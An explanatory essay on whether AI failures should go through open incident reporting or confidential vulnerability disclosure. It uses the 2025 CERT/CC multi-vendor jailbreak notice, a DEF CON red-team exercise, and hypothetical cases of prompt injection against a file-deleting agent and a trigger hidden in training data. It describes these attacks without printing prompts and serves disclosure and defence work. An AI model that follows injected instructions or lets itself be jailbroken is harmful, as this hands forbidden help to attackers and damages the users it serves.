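# Accident or Vulnerability: How AI Model Failures Are Classified for Disclosure

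## Open incident reports and confidential vulnerability reports

AI failures include a chatbot giving a child dangerous advice and a traffic camera reading the writing on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate. People who find them report them through channels that copy one of two older systems. In incident reporting, which is used in aviation and other safety fields, investigators collect accounts of what went wrong and publish the causes so that the rest of the industry can avoid a repeat. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which is used in software security, the finder tells the maker privately, and the public learns of the problem after the maker has had time to repair it. Some AI failures belong in both systems, because other developers need to hear about them and attackers could copy them.

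In spring 2025, for example, two people each reported a jailbreak, a way of framing a conversation that makes a chatbot stop applying its safeguards. The reports reached the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC's public notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists eight companies whose products were vulnerable to the first jailbreak with almost the same wording: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. The second worked on all of them except Meta's. A user could then get instructions on subjects such as weapons, controlled substances and malware. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor on its own but thought the risk was higher because the same ones worked on so many companies'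 products.

A safety engineer would look at that list and suspect a shared cause in how the industry trains or guards its models, which developers not on the list would also want to know about, while a security engineer would notice that anyone who learns the pattern can use it immediately.

CERT/CC filed the case as a vulnerability, but DeepSeek disagreed. Its staff concluded that the model had made up the "internal parameters" it appeared to reveal and that no real information had leaked. They classed the report as a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability. The notice leaves the disagreement unresolved. Its description names DeepSeek among the affected products, while its vendor list marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak. CERT/CC also credits "various affected vendors" with providing statements and changing their services, but the notice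 prints only DeepSeek's statement.

### What the words mean

Part of that dispute is about vocabulary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares existing reporting forms and proposes a shared one, defines four terms.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects of using an AI system |
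| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy |
| Hazard | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident (the usual word among safety engineers) |
| Vulnerability | A set of conditions that may lead to an incident (the usual word among security professionals, for threats to software) |

Hazard and vulnerability have the same core definition, but they are used by different professions. A safety engineer would call a jailbreak pattern that nobody has yet abused a hazard, while a security engineer would call it a vulnerability. Security engineers also assume that somebody may exploit the weakness on purpose, and confidential reporting depends entirely on that assumption.

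Other definitions of vulnerability are narrower. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes the one behind the main international catalogue of software vulnerabilities: an exploitable weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions fits this definition poorly, because it leaks no secret and takes down no service, and it is debatable whether "integrity" covers a model's refusal to discuss weapons. DeepSeek's reasoning that there is no vulnerability without a leak is close to this definition. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* has a looser definition, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak easily meets it if a chatbot's content rules count as a security policy. The *FLARE-AI* definition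 of a flaw is nearly the same but widens "security" to include safety and other unwanted effects, so the reporter doesn't have to argue that content rules are a security policy.

The boundary of the term "incident" is also unclear. CERT/CC recorded no harm from the 2025 jailbreaks, but a breach of policy is enough under the *FLARE-AI* wording. A strict reader could therefore say that an incident occurred as soon as the first live chatbot answered a forbidden question.

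Two further terms describe how a model came to misbehave. Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that can make a system's guardrails fail. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, though it need not work across many companies' models, as the 2025 patterns did. Misalignment is model behaviour that departs from the goals, instructions or limits its developer intended. Unlike a jailbreak, it needs no attacker. Cattell and colleagues use "flaw" in a similar sense, for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope set by the designers.

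### Why aviation publishes causes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the rules for air travel, governs crash investigations through Annex 13 to its founding convention. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the central clause, under which the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators can publish their findings because nobody is trying to repeat the crash, so an account of a worn part or a confusing procedure helps every airline that flies the same aircraft and gives nothing useful to anyone else.

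For events short of a crash, the United States has the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under the FAA's *AC 00-46F* (2021), pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else may report actual or potential deficiencies in aviation safety. NASA removes the names to protect the people who report, but the causes are open to all. It publishes periodic findings for the industry and the public, as the FAA explained in the circular's previous edition.

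This openness is limited when harm may be intentional. NASA tells reporters that its promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes such as hijacking and bomb threats. Staff forward such reports to the responsible agencies with the reporter's identity attached. Crash investigations also tend to become less open when someone suspects an attack. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that crashes involving conflict zones, suspected hostile acts or intelligence matters make up a disproportionate share of the investigations that never end in a full public report.

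The firm also attributes delays to criminal trials and governments' conflicts of interest. Some of the silence therefore protects a prosecution or a state, and much less of it seems intended to keep a method from imitators, so it would be premature to conclude that aviation is adopting the security model. ICAO treats the silence as a defect. In March, ICAO (2026) announced new standards, which apply from November 2028, to prevent conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations. In a presentation on the amendment, ICAO traced it to recent accidents with suspected "unlawful interference", where observers doubted that investigators could work independently, and listed remedies such as handing the inquiry to another state.

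### Why software security waits

In software, someone is usually trying to repeat the event. CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give an adversary the advantage until a remedy arrives. Security professionals address this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC says participants repeatedly ask what they should do with what they know and "Who else needs to know what, and when?"

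Cybersecurity bodies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain describe current practice in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The following sequence comes from that document and CERT/CC's guidance.

1. Private report. The finder sends the vendor a summary of the vulnerability and, usually, a proof of concept: a minimal demonstration that the problem is real. If the vendor does not answer, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. CISA wants vendors to keep this channel apart from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident, and to respond within a stated time, for example two to three business days.
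2. Triage. The vendor's staff check whether they can reproduce the problem, judge the risk to users and decide what to repair first. Some reports fail here because they are too vague to reproduce or describe something the vendor already knows.
3. Fix. Engineers write a patch or find another way to block the attack. CISA recommends that they let the finder test it, and that they search the product for other vulnerabilities of the same class.
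4. Embargo. While this work goes on, everyone involved stays quiet. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines an embargo as an informal agreement among the participants not to publish information about the vulnerability until a set time, and counts exploits (working methods of attack) as such information.
5. Advisory. The vendor or coordinator publishes what the vulnerability affects, how serious it is and what users should do, on a page that requires no login. A CVE identifier (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the standard catalogue number for one publicly disclosed vulnerability. A CVSS score (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is a number that expresses how severe it is.

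Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes an embargoed vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It shortens this period when attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability and lengthens it when the repair requires a change to an industry standard. CERT/CC defends the deadline by arguing that finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they must go public themselves to force the vendor to act. CISA adds that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk, since attackers may discover the same vulnerability on their own, and that every extra participant makes a leak more likely.

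The 2025 jailbreaks went through these steps with some difficulty. CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. The final notice briefly explains how each pattern works but includes no prompts. This is consistent with CERT/CC's earlier practice. When it introduced the 45-day rule in October 2000, Government Technology reported that it would continue to withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a vulnerability. Turning a description of an ordinary software vulnerability into an exploit can take weeks of skilled work, but a jailbreak is written in plain language, so a good description of one is already close to a working prompt.

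Fixes are also less definite for machine-learning models. Cattell and colleagues point out that repairing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that a model has no clear division between exploited and unexploited states. Users of a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are using. "Until a fix exists" sets a fairly clear date for a program with numbered releases, but for a chatbot it can be hard to tell when, or whether, that date has passed.

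### What the label decides

Classifying a flaw as an incident or a vulnerability also determines who learns of it, when, how much of the method is published, and what protections the person who reported it has.

An incident report can go straight to a public database that any developer can read, while a vulnerability report goes to the vendor and others who can help. Before it publishes, CERT/CC shares information with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products are safe, and with critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk. Much less of this sharing happens in AI. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even where the competitors' models plausibly share the weakness, so a person who finds a flaw in eight companies' products has to tell each of them or find a coordinator who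 will.

When to disclose a vulnerability depends on what attackers already know. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the working rule in cybersecurity: defenders can discuss a vulnerability widely if attackers widely know of it, but should lean towards secrecy until the vendor can patch it if very few people know. Accidents don't require this calculation. The post gives the example of a facial recognition camera. If the camera regularly fails to recognise people with certain features as human, it harms those people, and the public needs a plain account of the harm. If burglars can alter their faces to become invisible to the camera, the right response depends on how easy the trick is, how many people know it and how many homes have the camera.

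Incident forms seldom include those questions. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, but it does not collect the facts that a security team needs to decide how much to reveal. The paper proposes either adding a security extension to the framework or creating a separate process for attacks. It also opposes requiring detailed attack documentation for a robot injury or a human rights complaint, because that buries the information that matters. Such harms can occur without an attack, just as contaminated lettuce can kill without anyone having attacked the food supply. Because a first report often leaves it unclear whether an accident has exposed a vulnerability, the paper recommends a clear route for staff to move a case from the safety process to the security one.

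The sharpest difference is in legal protection. US aviation rules, which NASA (2021) reproduces, bar the FAA from using these reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule can also escape the penalty by reporting within ten days, provided the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate". A security researcher could never meet that condition, because probing a system is always deliberate. Researchers depend instead on a safe harbour, a promise in the vendor's disclosure policy. In CISA's sample wording, the vendor treats good-faith research as authorised, promises not to sue, and agrees to make the authorisation known if a third party sues. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which tells US civilian agencies to publish such policies, explains that without clear assurances, some researchers will fear legal reprisal and not report. But the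 sample promise covers only research that complies with the policy. If a company's policy covers vulnerabilities and the company decides that a jailbreak is not one, the finder cannot be sure that the promise applies.

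## When a model's failure is also a method of attack

A company deciding whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability can ask whether another person could use it as a method of attack. The answer depends on quantities that are hard to measure, but this criterion works better than two others, which both misclassify some AI failures. Writers on AI incidents mostly ask whether somebody caused the harm on purpose, and software security specialists ask which properties of the system the flaw damages.

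### Intent

*When it comes to AI incidents* sorts six real cases by intent. Three were accidents: a traffic camera mistook a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, an Alexa device recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old, and a Character.ai chatbot allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. The other three allegedly involved attackers. Fraudsters in China used face-swapping software to get past facial recognition, a hate campaign put antisemitic pictures into Google's image results for "Jewish baby strollers", and someone sent fraudulent prompts to an AI trading agent, which then transferred 55.5 ETH (a cryptocurrency) out of a wallet.

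The division works here because all six events had already happened, so an investigator could look for a culprit. It is also useful because accidents and attacks need different remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists customer identity checks and stronger model security for deliberate misuse, and failure cause analysis for unintentional harm.

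A flaw that a tester finds before it has caused harm is only a hazard, and nobody can yet tell whether the first harm will come from an accident or an attack. The tester's intent doesn't help classify it, since she caused the failure deliberately to get it fixed.

Intent is also a poor way to classify misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, but concedes that it can be hard to tell which category a particular misuse belongs to. A jailbreak, for example, is a failure of the model's safety training caused by an adversary.

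*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reporting scheme for AI security incidents in which reporters record the attacker's malicious intent to confirm that the event belongs in the scheme. Under that rule, if a curious student and a criminal use the same jailbreak, only the criminal's use is a security incident. Yet describing the jailbreak in public carries the same risk in both cases.

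### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The software definition of a vulnerability rests on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it does not depend on motive. Bieringer and colleagues take their definitions of these properties from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000. Confidentiality means that unauthorised people cannot obtain the information, integrity means "accuracy and completeness", and availability means that authorised users can get access when they need it. In their scheme, an AI security incident has to affect at least one of these and also lead to harm, for example to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights or property.

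This definition of integrity does not cover a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because the instructions may well be accurate and complete, which makes them more dangerous.

The same wording also covers failures that involve no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) discusses two cases in which lawyers gave courts briefs containing case law that a language model had made up. The invented judgments were inaccurate, so under the ISO wording the system lost integrity. A narrower reading, in which integrity means that nobody has tampered with the system, would exclude these cases and probably the jailbreak too, since a jailbreak changes nothing in the model.

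The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has partly closed this gap by adding a category. A presentation by Vassilev, hosted by NIST, lists four possible goals for an attacker. Three correspond roughly to the classic properties: disrupting access to the model, causing incorrect output, and learning about the training data or the model's parameters. The fourth, misuse, means deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that the owner of a generative system has placed on its use. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning includes misuse for generative systems, which produce text or images, but not for predictive systems, which classify or forecast. The added category covers jailbreaks well, but it applies only when someone acts deliberately, so it is also hard to apply to a flaw that nobody has used yet.

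Attacks on older machine-learning products have also been treated unevenly. Cattell and colleagues compare two of them. Proofpoint's email protection system received a CVE entry for a weakness that let attackers build a copy of its model, although building a useful copy took a great many examples with their scores. When researchers at Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC issued a vulnerability note, but the case received no CVE entry.

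*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) observes that AI vendors may see no need to update their disclosure policies as long as they can frame AI vulnerabilities as breaches of traditional security goals, such as keeping outsiders from running code on their servers. Those policies then don't clearly cover a harmful answer that leads to no such breach.

### Exploitability

The software definition also requires that somebody can exploit the weakness. This condition is useful on its own. Applying it means asking whether another person can cause the failure at will, whether that person gains by it, and whether the same method works on other models.

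The first question depends on two rates:

- p is the failure rate in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to cause the failure.
- q is the success rate of someone who chooses the input in order to cause it.

Cattell and colleagues point out that users expect a spam filter to miss some messages. A report of one missed message, or even thousands, is evidence about p and may lead to little more than an update of the training data. A report of an easy way around the filter is evidence about q, and it is much more serious because any spammer can use it.

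As an invented example, suppose people send a chatbot 100 million ordinary messages a day, and each message has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a certain failure. The company should expect 100 accidents a day, and neither it nor its users can predict who will have them. Someone trying to cause the failure with ordinary messages would need to send about 693,000 for an even chance of success.

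Now suppose a tester finds an input that causes the failure in 60% of attempts, so q is 0.6. Anyone who has this input can cause the failure deliberately. They need fewer than two attempts on average and have a 94% chance of succeeding within three.

If N is the number of ordinary uses per day and A is the number of deliberate attempts, then

failures per day = N × p + A × q

Suppose that before publication the tester and a few others make 10 attempts a day, causing 6 failures on top of the 100 accidents. After publication, 10,000 people try the recipe once a day and cause 6,000 failures. There are still 100 accidents, because publication raises A but doesn't change p. If nobody had found a recipe and q were no higher than p, the same 10,000 attempts would cause about one extra failure every hundred days. Publishing a failure that has no known recipe therefore gives attackers almost nothing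 to use.

A is the least certain of these numbers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model. Those findings may not apply to jailbreaks, which need no special skill to copy. Whether publication does net harm also depends on what defenders do with the information.

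The two rates also need different tests. A company can estimate p by sampling ordinary conversations, but rare failures are easy to miss. If p is one in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing any failures. The measured q is the highest rate anyone has achieved so far, so it can rise without any change to the model. If somebody finds a better input, a failure that looked like a random accident becomes a method of attack.

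A high q matters much less if nobody gains from the failure. Many chatbots will write an insult when a user asks for one, but only that user sees it. A user could also easily prompt a model to invent a court judgment, but would have little use for it. The invented judgments did harm because the lawyers believed them. By contrast, a person who obtains working weapons instructions gains something, and other people bear the harm.

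An attack method has a larger effect when it works on several models. The first of the 2025 jailbreaks that CERT/CC published worked on the products of eight companies. If one company fixed its product, attempts would succeed less often there but just as often on the other seven, while publication would raise the number of attempts on all eight. A private report to a single vendor would therefore have protected only that vendor's users.

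There is no standard way to check whether a flaw carries over to other systems. Bieringer and colleagues call this an open research question, noting only that most models are vulnerable to most attacks. When three of them used their scheme to tag the same five incidents, their tags overlapped by an average of 0.71, where 1 means identical tags. They disagreed most about harm, and also about whether an incident would generalise to other systems. The sample is very small, and outsiders would probably agree less because the taggers had helped design the scheme.

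### How learned models differ from software

For ordinary software, the two rates are usually close to 0 or 100 percent. A vulnerability usually works against a given version or it doesn't, though some depend on timing. Ordinary users seldom trigger it, because they have no reason to enter the strange input it needs. For a learned model, both rates can take any value. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next.

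In the position paper *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer and colleagues argue that AI security has diverged from established vulnerability disclosure, citing several differences between AI and software. They expect AI to produce more incidents, and so more reports than people could check by hand, which is why they want reports to be machine-readable. AI is also harder to defend. They write that many known mitigations do not provide security, though a mitigation may make an attack difficult enough that a weakness never leads to an incident.

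The cause of a weakness is also harder to find. It may lie in the training data, in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or in the surrounding code, and a company may have taken any of these from someone else. There may be no single line of code to patch. Operators also use models in ways the developer did not plan, such as a healthcare bot that gives legal advice, so a weakness that is harmless in one product may be serious in another.

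A software patch normally brings q to zero for everyone who installs it. Models lack a clean patch, so somebody has to decide how low q must be before a disclosure embargo ends. In the invented example, suppose the company retrains the model and q falls from 0.6 to 0.05. Engineers could reasonably call that a large improvement, but 10,000 attempts a day would still produce 500 failures.

*Mind the Gap* recommends an independent body that receives reports in confidence and withholds some of them or publishes them only in aggregate. If the vendor does not want to expose its model, the body could publish the weakness as shown on a substitute model, certify that the substitute reproduces it faithfully, and keep the vendor's identity hidden. This would protect the vendor's intellectual property and reputation, but it would do much less to keep the method from attackers, because a substitute is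 faithful only if the same method works on both models.

### The DEF CON exercise

In August 2024 the organisers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference, tried out public flaw reporting on a real model. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model that filters harmful requests and answers. McGregor and colleagues describe the event in *To Err is AI*, and some of them sat on the panel that judged the reports.

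The organisers asked participants to show that the system fell short of its documentation, which made deliberately unachievable claims. The panel judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not report failures while hiding the many times the model had behaved well. Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

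Most reports were about getting around the safeguards to obtain harmful output. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, most often because the participant had given an example of a known failure type without showing a systematic flaw. McGregor and colleagues see such examples as similar to software vulnerabilities, but they do not think one bad answer contradicts the documentation of a system that everyone expects to fail sometimes.

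"Vulnerability" was an awkward word for other reasons too. A flaw could cause harm without an attacker, as the invented judgments did. Whether an answer was harmful could depend on the user's purpose or country, since some religious images are taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Because the panel defined a flaw as a departure from the model's stated purpose, participants could report only breaches of what the developer had written down.

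During the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreak prompts, so at the end of that day the panel stopped paying $50 for them and required evidence of a more general failure. Each refusal frustrated one security engineer, who then learned to build the larger demonstrations. He won $2,350, including $1,000 for the best body of work.

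The higher standard makes sense for measuring q, because one harmful answer shows only that the failure is possible, and it takes a series of logged attempts to show how often a method works. But the panel also wanted breadth, which an attacker may not need. A prompt that reliably produces one dangerous answer is enough for someone who wants that answer, so a company that applied the same rule to its most serious risks could reject a report it should treat as urgent.

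A policy researcher asked OLMo for legal advice, which the model readily gave, sometimes with made-up content. Anyone with a legal question could run into the same problem without using a trick. The panel changed the documentation to rule out legal advice, and publishing that change gave attackers nothing useful. The same remedy works much less well for a jailbreak. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open what vendors should disclose and when.

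The exercise also showed how hard it can be to locate a flaw. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, so some of the successful ones came from the way the organisers had connected the two models. The large share of jailbreak reports also partly reflects who attended, and McGregor and colleagues expect more varied reports from a broader public.

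### Four cases

The table applies the exploitability questions to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | p, in ordinary use | q, when someone chooses the input | Who could gain | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | Close to zero | High | A user who wants forbidden help | Sometimes affected |
| Rare unprompted insult | Low | No higher than p, unless someone finds a trigger | Hardly anyone | Possibly affected |
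| Agent that deletes files | Low, but costly | Unknown before an investigation | An outsider who can influence the agent | Possibly affected, if they use similar tools |
| Trigger hidden in training data | Close to zero | High for anyone who knows the trigger | Whoever planted or learned it | Affected if trained on the same data |

A universal jailbreak is the clearest candidate for confidential reporting. Ordinary users almost never find one by accident, so nearly all the harm comes from people who know the method, and one method gives them answers on many subjects. The case for secrecy is weaker if those answers are easy to find elsewhere.

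The insult belongs in an open incident report. At the hypothetical p of one in a million, 100 people a day would receive one, and other developers could learn from the cause. Cattell and colleagues note that some mistakes matter only in large numbers, while others are unacceptable to the developer even once. This distinction affects how urgently the company should act, but it doesn't help an outsider repeat the failure. If investigators found a phrase that triggered the insults, q would rise, but the phrase would help an attacker only if he could get it into someone else's conversation.

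The file-deleting agent is harder to classify. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, often using tools such as access to a computer's files. Pustozerova and colleagues list several ways tool use can go wrong. The tool may be faulty, or the agent may choose the wrong tool or use it wrongly. The tool may also work perfectly while the agent follows malicious instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The user sees the same missing files in each case.

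An investigator therefore needs the agent's messages, its memory and the material it read. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated text may be present only briefly and may not survive the incident. EU law requires operators of some systems to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. The investigator may also find no faulty component, since a failure can arise from the interaction of parts that each work as expected. Even if the log shows a plain accident, the developer still has to test whether an outsider could lead the agent into the same state. Until then it would be unwise to publish the exact text that came before the deletion.

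The hidden trigger is a vulnerability under every criterion. An attacker has deliberately placed examples in the training data that make the model misbehave when it meets a particular phrase. This compromises the integrity of the data, and anyone who knows the phrase can use the trigger. Sampling ordinary conversations would almost never reveal it.

Keeping the trigger phrase secret is still an imperfect answer, because the person who planted it already knows it, and every developer who trained on the same data may have the same problem. Bieringer and colleagues want reports to trace a weakness through the supply of data, weights and code so that affected parties can be notified. A developer who receives such a warning needs the phrase to search for the planted examples, but it is also what an attacker needs to exploit them.

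## What publishing a flaw gives to attackers and to defenders

Most accounts of an attack method help both attackers and defenders, as does the phrase that activates a hidden trigger, so a finder has to judge which side will gain more. Two models, one for computer security and one for AI research, list the quantities that decide this.

### Swire's model

Peter Swire, a law professor who had advised the Clinton White House on privacy, told a mailing list of security specialists that two slogans about secrecy are often wrong (*New paper on Security and Obscurity*, 2004). Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, because outsiders who can see how a system works will find its errors, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships.

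*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* uses two variables, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's synopsis. The first is how much disclosure helps attackers by pointing them to a weakness they would otherwise have missed. The second is how much it helps defenders by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. Each can be low or high, which gives four cases.

| | Attackers gain little | Attackers gain a lot |
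|---|---|---|
| Defenders gain a lot | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| Defenders gain little | Public domain: publication changes little | Military: keep it secret |

An abstract that Farber (2004) forwarded to his mailing list in *Interesting article on security and disclosure* gives the FBI and the CIA as an example of information sharing.

Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, named three ways computer security often differs from physical security: there are many attacks, attackers learn from each one, and they talk to each other. In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) imagined a householder who digs a pit in a path and covers it with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but once a survivor tells his friends or posts its location on the internet, it catches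 nobody. The householder can regain some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times.

By this reasoning, a chatbot's weaknesses should not stay secret for long. An attempt takes almost no effort, and the answer shows at once whether it worked. Jailbreakers also share what they find. *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025) puts the membership of a single Reddit forum on ChatGPT jailbreaks at about 141,000.

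The other variable, how much disclosure helps defenders, favours telling only a few people about flaws in hosted models. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many third-party users, when there is no way to tell only the friendly ones, and when no authority can make them adopt a defence. A hosted chatbot is the opposite case, because one company runs it and can change it for every user at once. For the 2025 jailbreaks, CERT/CC could write directly to the eight vendors involved. A new jailbreak for hosted models therefore seems to belong under information sharing in Swire's table. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer to mass-market software, because they have many unknown operators who may hear of a flaw only through a public notice.

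Swire's model uses only high and low values, not numbers, which drew criticism. A reviewer in Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) liked the paper but thought Swire underrated how hard it is to estimate what attackers learn from each attack. A defender who underestimates this will expect a secret to last longer than it will.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security to argue for full release. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether conclusions about software bugs apply to AI.

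Shevlane and Dafoe start with what attackers would have without the publication. Some could discover the method themselves, and others would hear of it from fellow attackers. Whether an attacker can apply what he reads depends on his skill and on how complete the published instructions are. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and it is wider when the published item takes little skill to use, as with ready-made exploit code or, at the extreme, a working jailbreak prompt.

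For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions and add three more:

- How many additional people will work on a solution?
- Does an effective solution exist, or is the weakness part of the system's basic design?
- How hard is it to get the solution to everyone who needs it?

The case for publishing is stronger for software bugs than for flaws in locks. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the bug on their own, so secrecy protects less. Lock flaws can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

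Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble the case of locks more often than that of software, since it tends to exploit social habits. Criminals once faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no company can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Detection tools help, but attackers can test their output against the detector and keep whatever passes. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their conclusion covers only security and leaves out benefits such as scientific progress, which could outweigh the harm.

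They were writing about AI as a tool for deceiving people, and a jailbreak is a different kind of problem. The weakness is in the model, and the company that hosts it can make a change centrally, as a website's owner can. It is unclear whether a superficial change is enough. If it is, a jailbreak resembles a software bug, but if the weakness comes from how developers train language models, it is closer to the locks.

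### A timing comparison

Both models leave out time, which matters a great deal when a fix is on the way. Publishing before the fix has a cost:

cost = E × q × H × D

- E is the number of extra attempts per day that publication causes.
- q is the success rate of someone who chooses the input, as in the previous section.
- H is the harm from one success.
- D is the number of days from publication to the fix.

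Publication also has a gain:

gain = K × q × H × S + R

- K is the number of attempts per day that attackers already make on other developers' products.
- S is the number of days by which publication brings forward those developers' fixes.
- R is the later harm that researchers prevent with what they learn.

Suppose eight hosted models share a jailbreak with q = 0.6, and each successful attempt does one unit of harm. Once the jailbreak is public, attackers make 10,000 attempts a day across the eight products, and each developer needs 20 days to fix it. Without publication, the seven developers who did not receive the report would take ten days longer. R is 5,000 units. All the numbers are invented.

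| Case | Attempts per day before publication | E | D | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers know the method | 80 | 9,920 | 20 | 119,040 | 5,420 |
| Most attackers already use it | 9,600 | 400 | 20 | 4,800 | 55,400 |
| Downloaded model, new method | – | 200 | 500 | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| Downloaded model, attackers have an easier way in | – | 10 | 500 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

In the first case the finder should wait. The developer who received the report has a fix after 20 days and the other seven have one by day 30, so the finder can then publish with very little harm and still keep the 5,000 units of research benefit. In the second case waiting protects hardly anyone and leaves seven developers exposed to attempts that are already happening. With these numbers, publishing immediately is better only if the method is already so common that attackers make more than about 6,700 attempts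 a day, roughly two-thirds of the number they would make after publication.

In the second case, most of the gain would also come if the first developer, or a coordinator, warned the other seven privately. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that developers pass such reports on. To that extent, publication makes up for the lack of a private channel, and a better channel would weaken the case for publishing.

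The last two rows concern a model whose weights are public. Fire and colleagues point out that no company can update a copy saved on somebody's laptop. The example assumes that people keep using such copies for 500 days. Waiting 20 days to publish the recipe only delays the harm by 20 days, so the finder has to decide whether to publish it at all. In the third row the finder should withhold the recipe indefinitely, though a warning without it may still be useful. In the fourth row publication does more good than harm because attackers hardly need the jailbreak, perhaps because someone already circulates a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

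E will not stay constant in practice. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites a software study by Browne and colleagues in which the total number of exploits grew roughly as the square root of the time since disclosure. At that rate, half of the exploits in the first 100 days would come in the first 25, so leaving a flaw unfixed does the most harm in the early days.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares software vulnerabilities and reports that attacks began sooner and reached more targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, but that the total volume of attacks was the same. Publication can add harm without adding attacks, because an attack in the month before a patch is more likely to succeed than one in the month after.

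### Whether attackers already have the method

*When it comes to AI incidents* recommends the cybersecurity rule that defenders can speak openly about what attackers already know. This amounts to saying that E is small. But it is hard to find out what attackers know. They may have learned the method from each other, or they may be able to find an equivalent one whenever they want.

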